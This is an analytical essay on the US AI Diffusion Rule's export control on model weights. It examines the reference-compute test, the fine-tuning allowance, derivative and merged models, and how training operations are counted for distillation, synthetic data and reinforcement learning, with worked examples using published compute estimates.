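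Self-classification depended on technical opinions that might not exist, as BIS acknowledged in the note by allowing reliance on them "should such opinions have been published." Without official guidance, an exporter would have had no clear right to rely on its own estimate of R, so in practice it would have had to ask BIS.

The rule contained no value for R. BIS directed exporters to a page on its website for guidance, but it is unclear whether BIS ever posted anything about R there. Nobody needed the number, since Commerce abandoned enforcement before the compliance date.

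The explanatory part of the rule describes a different test from Note 2, which was the binding text. There, BIS said it would exempt any closed model weaker than the best open one, as judged by the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. This test fits BIS's argument about incentives better than Note 2 does. It would have exempted a closed model that took a lot of compute to train but was weaker than the best open one. Note 2 would have exempted that model only if its training compute was below R.

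### DeepSeek as a test

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, less than three weeks before the rule took effect, and its reasoning model R1 one week after. Later that month Ege Erdil argued, in an article listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that R1 rivaled OpenAI's closed model o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Cost is not the same as operations, but Epoch AI has since estimated the operations for many open and closed models:

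| Model | Weights | Training operations (estimate) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

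Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The figure for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is easier to check. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). That comes to 3.0 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports training on about 15 trillion more tokens, which brings the total to roughly 5.9 × 10^24.

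Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the only model in the table above 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same, and Epoch estimates that it took one eighty-sixth of the compute. By BIS's argument, nobody had much reason to steal Grok 4 after January 2026, when Moonshot made an equally capable model free to download. But Moonshot had also published a description of its training methods, so R would have been close to the compute it had used, about a seventeenth of 10^26. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26, and xAI would still have needed a license to export Grok 4. Even if Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, R would have been far too low to remove that requirement.

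Note 2 would have worked as BIS intended if open developers had needed about as much compute as closed ones to reach the same level. Epoch AI finds that open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, and estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, or about 1.7 times in four months. If ability had simply followed compute, R would have been about 1.7 times lower than the largest known training run, Grok 4's, or roughly 2.9 × 10^26. That would have been enough to exempt many closed models. In fact, open developers caught up partly by training more efficiently, which kept R low.

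BIS might have avoided this problem by reading the sentence about algorithmic improvements to mean that exporters should always calculate R with the methods of January 2025. R would then have risen with the ability of open models, however little compute their developers had used to train them. But Note 2 set no base date, and this reading is hard to reconcile with its reference to the most efficient published methods.

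Note 2 could also have been too lenient once R passed 10^26. If R were 4 × 10^26, a company with better methods than the published ones might have trained a model well ahead of any open one with only 3.5 × 10^26 operations. It could then have exported the weights without a license, even though they would have been worth stealing.

BIS's argument about incentives is probably sound for most thieves and most models, but "no incentive" is too strong, however one measures power. A closed model that equals the best open one on average may still be better at something dangerous. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, longer than the four months it had found for general ability in May. Closed weights might also reveal something about their developer's unpublished techniques, which would interest a competitor even if the model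 itself were unremarkable.

### Open models in late 2026

Open models have stayed within months of the frontier. Epoch put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, Epoch measured a gap of about seven months in September 2026.

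Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open release of the summer. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the company published the weights on July 27, 2026, along with a detailed technical report and some of its training software. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model scored 57 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next-best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.

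There still seems to be no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though developers do not always disclose enough to be sure. One of the largest known open training runs is still that of Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and came out in July 2024. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

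Kimi K3 may have taken more or less compute than that. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card published with the weights. By the usual formula, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over five times the total for Kimi K2.5. At a more plausible 50 trillion tokens, training would have taken 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Chinese laboratories have far less compute than their American counterparts, although they can devote more of it to training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the new model scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. On these numbers, R would probably have remained below 10^26 until the repeal, in which case Note 2 would not have exempted any closed models.

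Grok 3, which xAI released as a closed model in February 2025, may become the first open model above 10^26 operations. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, estimates that its training took about 4.6 × 10^26, based on the size of xAI's cluster and the training time. Musk promised in August 2025 to publish the weights in about six months, as Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reported. He repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), but Epoch AI's *Grok 3* still lists the weights as closed.

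Publishing Grok 3 would not have changed R. Its ECI score is 138, below that of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, so it would not have been the most advanced published model. A company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a license, even though anyone could have downloaded Grok 3, which was trained with more than twice as many.

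## When fine-tuning brought an open model under control

The rule treated a private model built from an open one as closed, and counted both the original developer's training and any further training toward the 10^26 threshold. But the second sentence of Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 exempted such models if the further training stayed within an allowance.

BIS set the allowance at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of R, "whichever is higher." R is the reference compute from Note 2, the number of operations needed to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. Everyone therefore had the same allowance, whether they were fine-tuning a small open model or the largest one available.

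### The four conditions

Let B be the number of operations that went into the open base model, and F the number that went into the further training. ECCN 4E091 covered the derivative only if all of the following were true:

1. Nobody had published the derivative's weights.
2. B + F was at least 10^26.
3. B + F was at least R.
4. F was more than 2.5 × 10^25 and also more than 25 percent of R.

The list combines the 10^26 threshold in the entry's heading with Notes 1 and 2. BIS did not write the test out in this form.

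B should count even though somebody else did that part of the training, because the technical notes to the entry defined operations as those used for "pre-training and any subsequent training," without limiting them to a single developer. If only F counted, a derivative would also have needed 10^26 operations of further training before the entry covered it, so the allowance's limit of 2.5 × 10^25 would never have made a difference.

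The test is simpler than it looks, because the numbers fit together. Write T for the working threshold, which is 10^26 or R, whichever is higher. The allowance is always a quarter of T, since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26. A private derivative was therefore under control if

B + F ≥ T and F > T/4

Both conditions require the same amount of fine-tuning when B is three-quarters of T. If B is smaller, any fine-tuning that brings the total up to T also exceeds the allowance, so only the total matters. If B is larger, only the allowance matters, because exceeding it always takes the total past T.

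R probably stayed below 10^26 while the rule was on the books. If so, T was 10^26 and the dividing line was a base model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

Most people who fine-tune models would not have needed this algebra. If F was no more than 2.5 × 10^25, the derivative was exempt whatever B and R were, because a higher R could only raise the allowance. This made the exemption easier to check, because a company generally knows how much training it has done itself, but developers of open models do not always disclose their training compute, and BIS may never have published anything about R.

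### Why derivatives needed an allowance

Suppose a laboratory had published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a hospital in Boston had fine-tuned it on patient records with another 10^20. The hospital wanted to send the resulting weights to a partner hospital in São Paulo. Because those weights were private and the total was over 10^26, the hospital would have needed a license without the allowance. Its application would have faced a presumption of denial, even though its fine-tuning made up one two-millionth of the total and the partner could have downloaded the original model. Note 2 would have helped only if R were higher than the hospital's total.

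BIS wanted to avoid this. It recognized that users of open models may need to train them further for beneficial purposes, and said that "a relatively small amount" of additional training would not bring a model under control. The allowance could not have any effect until someone published a model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and Llama 3.1 405B had used about half of that.

BIS did not explain why it chose a quarter, but the choice has a consequence that fits its reasoning about open models. If a derivative was above the threshold and was uncontrolled only because of the allowance, F was at most a quarter of T and the total was at least T. At least three-quarters of the model's training had therefore gone into weights that anyone could download.

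That is an argument about operations, of course, and the last quarter of the training could matter more than the first three.

### Where the line fell for particular models

The table shows how much further training would have brought a private derivative under control if R was no higher than 10^26.

| Open base model | Base training (B) | Further training needed (F) | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
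| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 | Total |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^25 | Total |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | Total |
| Hypothetical model | 7.5 × 10^25 | Just over 2.5 × 10^25 | Both at once |
| Hypothetical model | 2 × 10^26 | Just over 2.5 × 10^25 | Allowance |

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these figures. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations. Many people instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The training program does not have to calculate changes to the frozen weights, which lowers the count from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4.

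A more ambitious project can still use only a small fraction of the allowance. *RedWhale* (2024) describes adapting a language model to Korean through continued pretraining, or further training on large amounts of ordinary text. The developers used a single Nvidia H100 chip for about 498 hours. Running at its theoretical peak the whole time, the chip would have performed 1.8 × 10^21 operations. At a more realistic 35 percent of peak, the total was about 6 × 10^20, or one forty-thousandth of the allowance.

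To bring Llama 3.1 405B under control, a company would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations. By the usual formula, that means training all 405 billion parameters on about 25 trillion more tokens, compared with the roughly 15.6 trillion Meta used to train the original model. The company would have used up the allowance at around 10 trillion tokens, but the model would have remained uncontrolled because the total was still well short of 10^26 operations.

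Kimi K2 is a more extreme case. To reach the threshold, a company would have had to do 32 times as much training as Moonshot did, or about 500 trillion tokens at 32 billion active parameters. It would effectively be making its own model, since starting from Kimi K2 would save it only 3 percent of the operations required.

For every base model trained with fewer than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, then, the rule treated a private derivative exactly like a model that a company had trained from scratch with the same total. Private derivatives of Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have come under control at 10^26 operations whether or not Llama's license terms prevent its weights from counting as published, which is one of the harder legal questions about Llama.

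No open model is known to have passed 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot would have needed to train Kimi K3 on about 120 trillion tokens to reach that, more than twice the 50 trillion that seems plausible. As far as public estimates show, the second sentence of Note 1 never affected any real model.

A company could have taken an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, added 2 × 10^25 more, kept the result private, and sent it abroad without a license under this entry, although the total was 2.2 × 10^26. A competitor that had trained a private model from scratch with half that total, 1.1 × 10^26 operations, would have needed a license. The first company's additional training could have used up to an eighth of the base model's compute before the company lost the exemption.

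If R had been higher, at 4 × 10^26, the same base would have been below three-quarters of the working threshold, and control of a private derivative would have depended on its total training operations, including those used for the base. The derivative would have needed another 2 × 10^26 operations to come under control, as many as were used to train the base.

Grok 3 may be the first model for which the allowance would have mattered. If the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 training operations is right and xAI publishes the weights as promised, every private fine-tune of Grok 3 would be above 10^26 from the start. Under the rule, only the allowance would have exempted these fine-tunes from the control, and it would have let companies add about 5 percent to xAI's training operations.

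### What it costs to use up the allowance

Epoch AI converts operations into money by working out how many hours of chip time they take and multiplying by the price of an hour. The number of chip-hours is

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

where peak speed is the number of operations per second that the chip could perform in theory, utilization is the share of that speed a training run achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For Nvidia's H800, Epoch uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. It assumes utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers.

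At 35 percent utilization, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 12 weeks on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $40 million. At 15 percent utilization, the job would take 47 million chip-hours, or 28 weeks on the same chips, and cost about $94 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

Bringing a derivative of Llama 3.1 405B under control would have cost more, about $100 million even at the higher utilization, because the company would have had to go far beyond the allowance.

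BIS counted operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations," so a company that moved to faster chips, or to a less precise number format that lets a chip do more per second, would have reached the same limit sooner and for less money. Because the limit was a fixed number of operations, the cost of reaching it would probably have fallen every year as chips improved.

Tens of millions of dollars is far more than a hospital or university group would spend on fine-tuning, which is presumably what BIS intended. But a well-funded software company could afford it.

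### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, has done further training at about this scale. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company built the coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The team chose Kimi K2.5 by testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how well they tracked a program's state.

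Cursor then trained the model in two phases. It began with continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of the pretraining used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage with passages of up to 256,000 tokens followed, and then a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The second phase was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Cursor updated all the model's parameters in this phase rather than training a small adapter.

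Cursor has not published the number of operations, but according to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. If the base took 5.9 × 10^24 operations, Composer 2 would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 in all. Cursor's share would be 1.8 × 10^25, about 70 percent of the allowance.

In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model started from the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which are exercises Cursor generates from real codebases. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85 percent of the compute to the company's additional training and reinforcement learning. That leaves 15 percent for Kimi K2 and K2.5 together, and implies a total of about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, 3.3 × 10^25 of them Cursor's.

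So Cursor had probably exceeded the allowance by about a third, but Composer 2.5 would still not have been controlled, because its total training compute was only about two-fifths of 10^26 operations.

These are rough estimates. Cursor does not say how it counts compute, and it is unclear how to count reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate a great deal of text to learn from. The estimate for the base also leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning. The main result, that the total is below 10^26, would hold even if the estimates were well off, since the Kimi models' share of the compute would have to be under 6 percent instead of 15 for the total to reach that level. The finding that Cursor exceeded the allowance is less certain, since a share of 19 percent or more would put its training within the limit.

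Moonshot's further training of Kimi K2, described in *Kimi K2.5*, roughly doubled the model's total training but took only about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than an eighth of the allowance. Moonshot published the resulting model, so it would have been exempt anyway.

For its next step, Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That is about 3.9 × 10^26 operations if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. The partners planned to launch their first joint model as early as July 8, 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. A private model of that size would have been well within ECCN 4E091 unless R had risen above that figure. Starting from Kimi K2.5 again would not have changed this, because Cursor would still have done nearly all of the training.

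Even then, the control would have mattered only if Cursor sent the weights abroad. Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor's products and development tools, so customers never receive the weights. License Exception AIA would have allowed Cursor to store them in its own secure facilities in most countries.

### Publishing the derivative

A company could always take a derivative out of the control by publishing it, even if its fine-tuning had exceeded the allowance, because the first sentence of Note 1 exempted published weights without any limit on compute.

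Suppose an American company had fine-tuned the open model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had used 4 × 10^25 more. It would have needed a license to send the private weights to a bank in Brazil, and would probably not have received one. If it had posted the weights on a public website instead, anyone could have downloaded them, including the bank. But if it had sent the weights to the bank first and published them a week later, it would have made an unlicensed export, because the weights were still private when they left the country.

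Once the derivative was public, it was itself an open model, so anyone who built on it could claim their own allowance.

### Two figures for one allowance

The AI Diffusion Rule contains two different numbers for the fixed part of the allowance. The limit is 2 × 10^25 operations in BIS's explanatory preamble but 2.5 × 10^25 in Note 1 itself.

The figure in Note 1 governs because the note became part of the Code of Federal Regulations and the preamble did not. The document's changes to the law begin after the a statement that the listed parts of the regulations "are amended as follows," and everything before those words is explanation. Courts may use a preamble to interpret an unclear regulation, but the note's figure of 2.5 × 10^25 is clear.

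The official version in the Federal Register has both numbers, so a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) does not settle the question. The notice only covers which version to follow if the copy that BIS posted early on its website differs from the official one.

There is also a reason to think BIS meant 2.5 × 10^25. That is a quarter of 10^26, so the fixed figure and the 25 percent figure agree when R is 10^26, which is also the point where R begins to raise the main threshold. With 2 × 10^25, they would agree when R is 8 × 10^25, which has no other role in the rule. The lower figure may be a typing error or left over from an earlier draft.

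The difference of 5 × 10^24 operations is nearly as much as the entire training of Kimi K2.5. A company that had added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a very large open model was exempt under the note, but would have seemed to need a license based on the preamble alone.

### Several companies, one model

The notes to ECCN 4E091 did not explain how to count operations when several companies train the same model in turn. For example, company A could add 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25, then pass the private weights to company B, which adds another 10^25. Each company has stayed within the allowance, but together they have added 3 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26.

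The better reading is that both companies' training counts. The test in Note 1 was how much additional training had gone into deriving the model from the published one, and the note did not mention who had done it. If each company counted only its own training, a single firm could have split a large training run among its subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. On this reading, company B would have had to find out how much training company A had done, and a careful buyer would presumably have covered this in the contract.

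The answer changes if company A publishes its version. Company B has then started from a published model and added only 10^25 operations, so it is within the allowance. B's model also descends from the original open model, with 3 × 10^25 operations added since then, but it would be strange to count A's training toward B's total when the results are already public and B might have no way of knowing about it.

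Publication would therefore have reset the count. A company could have trained an open model far past the allowance by publishing a checkpoint after every 2.5 × 10^25 operations and keeping only the latest stage private. This loophole would have been limited, because the company would have had to publish every earlier stage.

A variant of this might have troubled BIS more. Suppose a developer trains a private model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes an earlier checkpoint saved at 10^26. The finished model now derives from a published one, with only 2 × 10^25 operations of additional training. Note 1 required that the base model's parameters "have been" published, but didn't specify when or by whom. Read literally, it would have let the developer export the finished weights without a license under this entry. Some developers might have been glad to publish the checkpoint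 in return, particularly if they believed that most of the value came from the last stage of training.

### Merged models and adapters

Developers can combine models without further training. If two teams have fine-tuned the same base model in different ways, a developer can average the two sets of weights, number by number, and often get a usable model with some of the abilities of both. This takes almost no computation.

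Suppose the base again has 9 × 10^25 operations and each team has privately added 2 × 10^25. Both derivatives are exempt. When they are merged, the two rounds of fine-tuning add up to 4 × 10^25, which is over the allowance. Does the merged model count as having that much additional training, or none, because merging is not training?

BIS did not address merging, but its technical note on training data generated by other models specified that no operation should count more than once. Under that principle, the base model's training would count once, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Both teams' fine-tuning could still count, since these were separate operations. BIS would probably have counted both, because otherwise a company could have stayed under the threshold by training several copies of a model in parallel and merging them at the end. If the two teams had published their versions,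 the merged model would have been exempt, because merging would have involved no further training.

Adapters raise a different difficulty, because a company could have exported one without exporting the base model. An adapter's weights sit in a small separate file, which the recipient combines with an open model downloaded from somewhere else. A company could have done the same after ordinary fine-tuning by sending only the difference between the old weights and the new ones.

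The rule's definition of parameters covered "any value learned during training," which is broad enough to include the values in an adapter. The difference file is a slightly harder case, because its values are calculated by subtraction rather than learned directly. But anyone with the open model could use the file to recover the controlled weights in minutes, so BIS would have been very unlikely to accept that distinction.

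### Derivatives made abroad

The allowance was the same whatever country the base model came from. An American company's private derivative of a Chinese open model was subject to the same limits as a derivative of Llama. Above those limits, the company would have needed a license to send the derivative even to the Chinese company that had made the base model.

Section 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights, covered weights produced outside the United States only if they were "specified in ECCN 4E091" and came from a data center with chips subject to the EAR. ECCN 4E091 did not cover derivatives within the fine-tuning allowance, so the section did not apply to them. If a company in the United Arab Emirates had added 10^25 operations to an open model of any size, it could have sent the result to Brazil without a license from BIS, whatever chips it had used. If it had added 4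 × 10^25 operations to the open model trained with 2 × 10^26, it would have needed a license.

The note that kept foreign weights under control after fine-tuning complicates this a little, because it counted "any foreign produced item that is further trained" among foreign-made 4E091 items without mentioning the allowance. Taken by itself, that phrase would cover every fine-tuned model outside the United States, including the small Korean one. The preamble's explanation is much narrower and concerns only models already within the entry. The law firm ArentFox Schiff also interprets the note this narrowly.

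The narrower interpretation leaves a gap, though. Suppose a foreign laboratory trains a very large model on controlled chips and publishes it, and a second foreign company then privately trains it further, using 4 × 10^25 operations on chips made without American technology. The published base was never within ECCN 4E091, so the note about further training does not apply to it. The new weights also did not come from a data center with chips subject to the EAR. Both limits have been passed, but the derivative would probably have been outside US jurisdiction as long as it stayed out of the United States.

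## Counting compute for synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Every test in ECCN 4E091 depends on a count of training operations. The usual formula, 6 × N × D, works well when a model learns from text that people wrote, but developers also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by another AI model. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" and can acquire much of its ability with far less compute. A company could therefore have kept its own count low while benefiting from the compute used to train another model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls this the "distillation loophole." It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model that DeepSeek partly distilled into V3.

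BIS addressed the problem in Technical Note 3 to the entry. The note is four sentences long, and BIS's preamble does not discuss synthetic data.

### Technical Note 3 step by step

An exporter would have started with the operations used to train the student, and worked out what share of them involved training on data that a single model had generated and nobody had published. At ten percent or less, the note added nothing. Above ten percent, the exporter had to add the operations the teacher had used to generate the data. If the teacher's weights were unpublished, the exporter also had to add all the operations that had gone into training the teacher. The count was then

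student's training + data generation + teacher's training

with the last term at zero for a teacher whose weights were public.

Suppose a company trains a private flagship model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a small private model from scratch with 5 × 10^24. A fifth of the small model's training uses the flagship's unpublished answers. Under the note, the small model's count is more than 2.05 × 10^26, so the company would have needed a license to export it unless R was higher than that count. Without the note, its count would have been a twentieth of the threshold.

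This correction is severe because it counts all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, however little the student learned. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests a milder correction for the US and EU thresholds then in force. Under it, regulators would assume that reusing a model reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. The small model would then count as 5 × 10^25 operations at most, half the threshold.

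Under the note, different checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of a teacher counted as one model, so a company could not stay under ten percent by splitting data generation among them. If several private models had generated data used for more than ten percent of the training, the exporter had to add only the training operations of the model with the most.

Suppose a company trains a private student model with 2 × 10^25 operations. It uses 8 percent of those operations to train on data from model X, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and 7 percent on data from model Y, which took 9 × 10^25. Each teacher's share is below ten percent, but together they account for 15 percent. The exporter would have added Y's training compute, bringing the total to at least 1.1 × 10^26 and putting the student over the threshold. This assumes that the shares of several teachers add up, which is the more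 natural reading, though BIS did not say so outright.

Finally, no training operation could count twice. In BIS's example, model A generates data for models B and C, which both generate data for model D, and A's training counts toward D only once. The example also shows that inherited operations pass from a teacher to its student and then to that student's own student. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule for several teachers. If only the larger of B and C counted, A's training could count only once anyway, and the ban on double counting would be unnecessary in this example. BIS may have expected both B and C to count in some cases, but the note does not explain which.

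### Two open models and one private teacher

The ten percent test becomes harder to apply when the student starts from an open model. For example, a company might start with two published models, one trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, like Llama 3.1 405B, and the other with 3.3 × 10^24, slightly more than Kimi K2. It then trains each for another 10^24 operations, all on unpublished data from a closed model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

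| | Larger base | Smaller base |
|---|---|---|
| Student's operations, including the base | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Teacher's data as a share of all operations | 2.6% | 23% |
| Teacher's data as a share of the further training | 100% | 100% |
| Count if the student inherits the teacher's training | 2.39 × 10^26 | 2.04 × 10^26 |

The last row leaves out the operations used to generate the data. Only the smaller model inherits the teacher's compute when measured against all operations, but both models inherit it when measured against the further training alone.

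The note does not make clear whether BIS meant ten percent of all training operations or only of those in the further training. "Ten percent of the 'operations'" probably refers to all of them, because Technical Note 2 defines operations as those used in pre-training and any later training. But someone checking whether a derivative is within the fine-tuning allowance could reasonably apply the ten percent to the further training alone, since that is the training they are concerned with.

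The same 10^24 operations count against one model and not the other because they represent very different amounts of text. A model with 405 billion parameters processes about 410 billion tokens with that many operations, while one that uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K2 does, processes about 5 trillion and so trains on nearly thirteen times as much of the teacher's output. If a company trains all of an open model's parameters only on a private teacher's data, that data accounts for more than ten percent of all operations once the further training exceeds a ninth of the base model's training operations. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 1.7 trillion tokens.

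Most distillation projects are much smaller. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes the data set that DeepSeek made with R1 to teach smaller models, which has about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. Assuming 5,000 tokens per sample, the set has about 4 billion tokens. That is a tiny share of any modern model's total training, but it could easily be all of a model's further training.

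### Did inherited operations use up the allowance?

Under the four-part test, a count above 10^26 operations would have brought either derivative under control only if the further training also exceeded the allowance, which was 2.5 × 10^25 operations unless R was above 10^26. The company's own further training was 10^24 operations, or 4 percent of the allowance. If the teacher's training also counted as further training, the figure was 2.01 × 10^26, about eight times the allowance.

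The outcome therefore depends on whether inherited operations counted toward the allowance, which the text also leaves unclear. Note 1 measured the allowance in "additional training 'operations'," and BIS put the last word in single quotation marks to show that the technical notes define it, which favors counting them. BIS's preamble weighs against counting them, because it describes the allowance as covering operations "applied to" published parameters, and the teacher's training had taken place earlier, on a different model.

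Either answer has awkward results. If inherited operations did not count, a company could have distilled the best private model into Llama 3.1 405B, by training it on about 10 trillion tokens of the private model's output, and exported the result without a license under this entry. If they did count, and the ten percent applied to further training alone, a hospital that used 10^20 operations to fine-tune an open model on patient summaries written by a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have inherited two million times as many operations as it had used, and could have lost its exemption.

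Measuring the ten percent against all operations and counting inherited operations toward the allowance avoids both results. The hospital would then have kept its exemption, and a company that used a private teacher model's output for a substantial part of an open model's training would have lost it. This reading seems closest to the note's purpose, but an exporter would have been unwise to rely on it without asking BIS.

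### What BIS and others said about the note

Little guidance was available. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a web page with answers to common questions, covers chips, quotas and data centers but not how to count operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that fine-tuning counts but does not mention synthetic data. It also gives the allowance as 10^25 operations or 10 percent, but the figures in the published rule are 2.5 × 10^25 and 25 percent. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* has the right figures but does not discuss the note in its account of the weights control.

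Dean Ball's essay *Diffusion Confusion*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says the compute count includes reinforcement learning but describes it as "excluding synthetic data generation." Ball may have been thinking of Technical Note 2, which excludes "the collection and curation of the input training data." Technical Note 3, however, counts some synthetic data generation.

The most detailed reading is *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). It treats the ten percent as a share of pre-training operations. In the example above, that would give 2.6 percent for the larger base and 30 percent for the smaller, so the outcome would be the same as when all operations are counted. When there are several teachers, however, it would count the one that supplied the most data, whereas the note counts the one with the most training.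 In the earlier example, that means counting X instead of Y, for a total of about 5 × 10^25 operations, which would leave the student uncontrolled. It also mentions only the operations used to generate the data, and not those used to train the teacher, which are usually far more numerous.

### Publishing the data or the teacher

A company could have avoided this calculation by publishing the data set, even if it kept the student's weights private. Technical Note 3 applied only to data that was not "published" under section 734.7, so once anyone could download the teacher's answers, neither the compute used to train the teacher nor the compute used to generate the answers counted.

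There is some logic to this. Anyone with enough chips can train on public data, so a thief gains less by stealing the student's weights. But a company that published its data would also have given its competitors the most useful part of its work, and many companies would probably have preferred to apply for a license.

Publishing a teacher model's weights would have removed only the compute used to train the teacher from the student model's count. While Grok 3's weights were closed, its estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations of training compute would have been added to the count of any student with unpublished weights. If xAI had published Grok 3's weights, presumably only the compute used to generate the student's training data would still have been added, and the student's developer would have had no say in xAI's decision.

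Casper and colleagues also favor leaving open resources out of the count, because their origins are often poorly documented and everyone already has access to them. A developer could exploit this by releasing its own half-finished components, so they suggest that regulators count anything the developer released shortly before starting work, for example within six months. BIS included no such condition for data sets or models.

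### The cost of generating data

A model generates text with forward passes alone, which take about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. If the teacher and the student are the same size and the student trains once on every token, generation takes about a third as much compute as training. The proportion rises as the developer discards more of the output. A developer that keeps one answer in ten generates ten tokens for each one it uses, so generation takes more than three times as much compute as training.

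It is unclear whether the compute used to generate the discarded answers counted. Generating them was part of producing the data, but choosing among them looks like curation, which BIS excluded. Patel and colleagues similarly complain that the rule poorly represents how developers now generate and filter data in many steps, often using other models as filters.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) shows how the two activities can overlap. The method it describes, KITE, generates candidate examples, selects among them and fine-tunes the model on the selection, five times over. Generation took about 10 percent of the running time, selection 12 percent and fine-tuning 78 percent. Yet the selection step itself works by having the model write several answers to each candidate, to see how uncertain it is. An exporter could have called that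 step generation or curation, and the count would have changed accordingly. (Running time is only a rough guide to operations, since chips usually work less efficiently when generating text.)

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at a task. The compute for the training itself clearly counted, because Technical Note 2 covers any subsequent training. It is less clear whether the compute for generating the attempts counted. The better reading is that it did, because the same note says the count should include the operations for "all steps" in the training process, and reinforcement learning requires attempts. But a company could have argued that generating the attempts was data collection, and left that compute out.

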